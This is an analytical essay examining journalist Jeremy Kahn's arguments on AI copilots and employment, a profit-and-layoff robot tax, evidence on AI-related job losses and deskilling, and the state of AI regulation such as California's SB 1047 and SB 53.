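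On jobs, Kahn argued that AI could do some of the tasks in most people's work but not all of them, so it would still need human supervision. He also said demand for accountants, lawyers, doctors and software developers exceeds supply, which keeps their fees high and leaves many small businesses without their services. If AI copilots let more people do this work, he argued, prices should fall and customers should buy more of it.

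Kahn's favorite example, which he gave to Alation, was accounting. The United States had so few accountants for public companies that some states were considering lower certification standards. Kahn thought someone with a two-year degree in bookkeeping could take on some of this work with help from an AI copilot. He hoped people who had lost good factory or office jobs and ended up in retail or hospitality could return to the middle class this way.

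Sangani, the host, pointed out that professionals learn judgment over years of practice. An auditor has to know when a company's accounts look fishy, and a bookkeeper may not. Kahn replied that developers could train copilots on experts' unspoken knowledge, so that the software would coach beginners as a senior colleague does. He also wanted vendors to prove that people do better work with a copilot, such as catching fraud, and not just that the copilot can pass the accounting exam.

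That is a sensible standard, but Kahn didn't address a dilemma it raises. The bookkeeper won't be able to catch the copilot's mistakes if its judgment is poor, but if its judgment is as good as an expert's, the employer may wonder why it needs the bookkeeper. Kahn's plan works best when the software is good enough to teach but still needs someone to check it, and AI may not stay at that level for long.

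### A tax on growing firms that fire people

Kahn proposed the robot tax to make employers prefer AI copilots that assist workers to systems that replace them. Economists had suggested versions to him in which officials would calculate an automated system's competitive advantage over human workers. He thought this would be too hard for a tax agency and offered a cruder test, under which a firm would pay if it was deploying AI and carrying out mass layoffs while its profits were growing.

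The following three firms are hypothetical. Each has 1,000 workers and installs AI to answer customers' questions.

| Hypothetical firm | Annual profit | What happens to the staff | Robot tax? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Rises from $50 million to $60 million | Lays off 200 | Yes |
| Birch | Falls from $50 million to $5 million | Lays off 200 | No, because its profits are falling |
| Cedar | Rises from $50 million to $60 million | 200 leave over two years and Cedar replaces none of them | No, because it lays nobody off |

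Kahn exempted firms like Birch because he didn't want to penalize a failing business that had to cut jobs to survive. But the exemption could be very large. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns. Profits fall at many firms in a recession, so the tax would stop applying to them just when they were most likely to replace people.

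Cedar ends up with the same profits and the same 800 workers as Alder but pays no tax. Kahn spoke more loosely to the Washington AI Network, describing a company "shedding workers", which might include Cedar. A government could tax companies like Cedar by counting unfilled vacancies, but it would then also tax firms that were shrinking for ordinary reasons.

Sangani's main objection was that when a company lets people go, it's hard to show that AI was the sole reason. Kahn answered that the tax authority wouldn't have to show this. It would assume automation was responsible if a firm was making a big effort to automate, growing its profits and still cutting many workers.

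This makes the tax easier to run but less accurate, and it will get less accurate as AI spreads. According to figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 25% of American workplaces used AI by late 2026, and more than half of those with over 250 employees expected to use it within six months. Once nearly every large company uses AI, Kahn's test will apply to almost any profitable company that has mass layoffs, whatever the reason. Some people would support such a tax, but it isn't really a tax on robots.

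Sangani also worried that companies might avoid a robot tax in perverse ways, as food companies did with a labeling law. His son is allergic to sesame, and when Congress required companies to label it, many added sesame flour to their products so they wouldn't have to clean their production lines. Sangani then changed the subject, so Kahn never answered. A growing firm could avoid the tax by, for example, moving its customer service to a contractor or delaying layoffs until a bad year.

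Economists objected to robot taxes long before Kahn's book. In 2017, former Treasury secretary Larry Summers called the idea "protectionism against progress," as Fortune (2026) noted when Bill Gates renewed his call for such a tax in August 2026. Robert Seamans of New York University also warned in 2017 that robot taxes would discourage investment. Kahn's version partly avoids this problem because a growing firm could buy as much AI as it liked if it kept its staff. But a tax on layoffs also makes hiring riskier, so some firms might hire fewer people.

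Another approach is to spend the money on the people who lose out. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argued in The American Prospect (2026) that AI could pay for a mass employment program. Such a program would help people like those Cedar never hired, because nobody would have to establish why they were out of work.

### Fewer openings, few mass layoffs

As of late 2026, Kahn had been right that AI would not cause mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and unemployment fell only because people left the workforce. Still, there is little sign that AI has caused large job losses across the economy.

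Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, a little over 0.1% of American payroll jobs. As Lichtenberg points out, the count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, so a firm like Cedar wouldn't appear in it. It also relies on companies' own explanations. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. AI's abilities didn't decline sharply between those months, so the numbers may partly reflect which explanations companies found convenient.

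Payroll records are better evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied data on millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement. But in occupations where AI can do much of the work, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

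Kahn expected copilots to help people with little experience get into skilled work, as in his bookkeeper example, but inexperienced workers are the ones now falling behind. The payroll study doesn't settle the matter, because it sorts people by age and occupation, not by whether they have the usual qualifications. A 40-year-old bookkeeper moving into accounting could be doing well without affecting these figures. But Kahn's hope depends on employers opening more junior positions, and there is no sign of that in the study.

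Kahn had noticed the change himself by September 2025, when he appeared on *Fortune AI Editor Jeremy Kahn on How AI Is Rewiring Our Lives* (2025), an episode of The Minor Consult, a podcast hosted by the dean of Stanford's medical school. He said companies planned to hire far fewer programmers, especially junior ones. Some companies that had tried to fully automate their call centers had backed off because customers' problems were too varied, but they might still need fewer people as they grew. He hoped AI would help more people start one-person businesses, but admitted it was not yet clear whether this would make up for the lost jobs.

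Kahn hadn't become a pessimist by February 2026, when he wrote a Fortune article criticizing the flawed assumptions in a viral blog post about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers. Still, "red herring" was too dismissive, and the hardest test of his forecast is yet to come. Cameron (2026) reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that Goldman's economists expect AI to displace more workers after 2027, and Kahn had always assumed that AGI wouldn't arrive within five years.

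### Draft first, then ask for criticism

Kahn's worry about human skills starts with the design of chatbots. He told MIT Sloan Management Review that a chatbot gives a fluent, plausible summary without prompting people to ask where the information came from. Sometimes the system itself can't trace the source. A page of Google results at least has links, and anyone who wants more than a line or two has to click on one, though people once complained that Google would make everyone stupid. Many chatbots now search the web and show links too, which weakens this criticism, but it's still easy to read the answer and ignore the links.

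His argument about writing has aged better. People often discover holes in their reasoning when they write it out in full that they can miss in a few bullet points. If they give a chatbot the bullet points and ask for an essay, the chatbot fills in the connections and they never find out whether the argument worked. Kahn said that Jeff Bezos had more or less banned PowerPoint presentations at Amazon for a similar reason.

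He therefore advised people to write the first draft themselves and then ask AI to criticize it. Kahn preferred to treat a chatbot as a senior colleague who may notice what the writer has missed, rather than as a junior one who produces drafts, as many people do. People then benefit from the system's wide knowledge and still practice the skill. This takes longer, though, and many people use chatbots mainly to save time. Kahn wanted developers to design products that discourage overuse, but conceded that they have no real incentive to do so.

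Kahn argued that checking AI's work is no substitute for doing some of it. He told Pioneers of AI about Jessica Marquez, a NASA researcher who studies how people work with automated systems. He said people whose only job is to monitor a machine almost always do it badly, because they can't stay alert for long. NASA tried various remedies, and Kahn said the only one that worked was introducing faults at random intervals, so that people knew something might go wrong at any time.

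Airline pilots who rely on the autopilot can lose the skills they need when it fails, and may take dangerously long to recover from the surprise, so they practice emergencies in a simulator at least once a year. Kahn suggested that offices do something similar. For example, a company could ask its salespeople to write a pitch without AI once a quarter.

Two studies published in 2025 suggest that he was right to worry. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish clinics began using it to spot growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so changes in patients or workload may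 explain some of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the decline came within months.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practiced math with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students who practiced without AI, but did 17% worse than them when they took an exam without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers did even better in practice, and about as well on the exam as those who practiced without AI. The results support Kahn's claim that design matters a great deal, though they concern failing to learn a skill rather than losing one.

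Kahn was less convincing about how people should prepare for a changing job market. He said workers would have to be flexible. Sam Ransbotham, a Boston College professor and one of the MIT Sloan Management Review hosts, wondered whether this had any more substance than "buy low and sell high", and asked what a listener should do tomorrow to become more flexible.

Kahn admitted that he wasn't sure he had "really great answers". He thought people become adaptable only by practicing, so schools might change how students learn from term to term, and employers might deliberately introduce disruption, as NASA does with faults in training. The comparison is weak because a planted fault trains someone to notice and fix a particular kind of failure, and an instructor can tell whether they succeeded. It's much less clear that changing how a student learns algebra would help them change careers at 45.

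### Companies that ask for rules, then oppose them

When Kahn said at the Fortune event that nobody should trust the leaders of AI companies, Shontell pointed out in their defense that some had asked for regulation. Kahn replied that whenever anyone proposed regulation, they opposed it, and that their attitude was "oh, but not like that." He cited California's SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the US Copyright Office's work on AI.

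He was more sympathetic to AI executives a few months later. Altman had asked Congress to regulate AI while OpenAI lobbied against regulation, and Kahn told Alation that many people saw this as hypocrisy. He thought the executives were trapped, because as heads of companies they felt obliged to keep up with their competitors, even though as individuals they wished the government would set rules for everyone. He had the same impression of Hassabis and Amodei. He said they were almost begging regulators to stop them from doing what they were committed to doing.

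Competition explains why a company that fears a race would stay in it, but it explains much less well why the company would oppose rules that also slowed its rivals. A company might have honest objections to a particular bill, as Kahn himself did. But his kinder account rests partly on what executives told him about their private wishes, while their lobbying is documented. His advice in July not to trust them is still the safer guide for a legislator.

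California's SB 1047 is the best example of the kind of regulation Kahn would accept. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but Kahn still defended it. He pointed out that many of its provisions would have applied only after an incident causing more than $500 million in damage, and that smaller models fell below its size threshold.

Kahn took some of the objections to California's bill seriously. Developers of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, feared being liable for what strangers did with it. Businesses that fine-tune a model, or train it further for their own purposes, feared being liable for flaws in the original. Kahn agreed that this could be unfair. He also said critics were upset about criminal liability for individuals, although lawmakers had removed the bill's criminal penalties the month before the veto. The only thing he found really unreasonable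 was that California was acting alone, because he didn't want fifty states to have fifty different AI laws.

Kahn preferred a federal law that would set general principles and leave the details to an agency. The agency could consult experts and revise its rules as the technology changed, without going back to Congress each time. This answers Kirkus better than anything he said about social consensus, because legislators would only have to agree on the principles. But they would still have to pass the law, and Kahn expected little regulation if Donald Trump won the 2024 election.

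On The Minor Consult in 2025, Kahn suggested asking even less of legislators. An industry would agree on its own standards for testing AI, and the law would forbid companies to sell products that didn't meet them. He said many businesses would welcome this because they were afraid to use AI without such standards. The danger is that AI companies, which Kahn had told everyone not to trust, might write weak ones. He made a better proposal in the Alation interview, where he said professional bodies should help set standards for the copilots their members use. Doctors and accountants have reputations to protect, so they are less likely to be lenient with vendors.

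Since then, California has done more than Congress. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, as Kahn had expected. In May 2026 Casar complained in The American Prospect that the only major AI proposal to advance in that Congress was a failed attempt to block state rules. Casar is partisan, but Kahn also wrote that September that regulation had mostly stalled. The Kirkus critic's doubts about political institutions look well founded in Washington, while the state-by-state approach Kahn wanted to avoid has produced a law.
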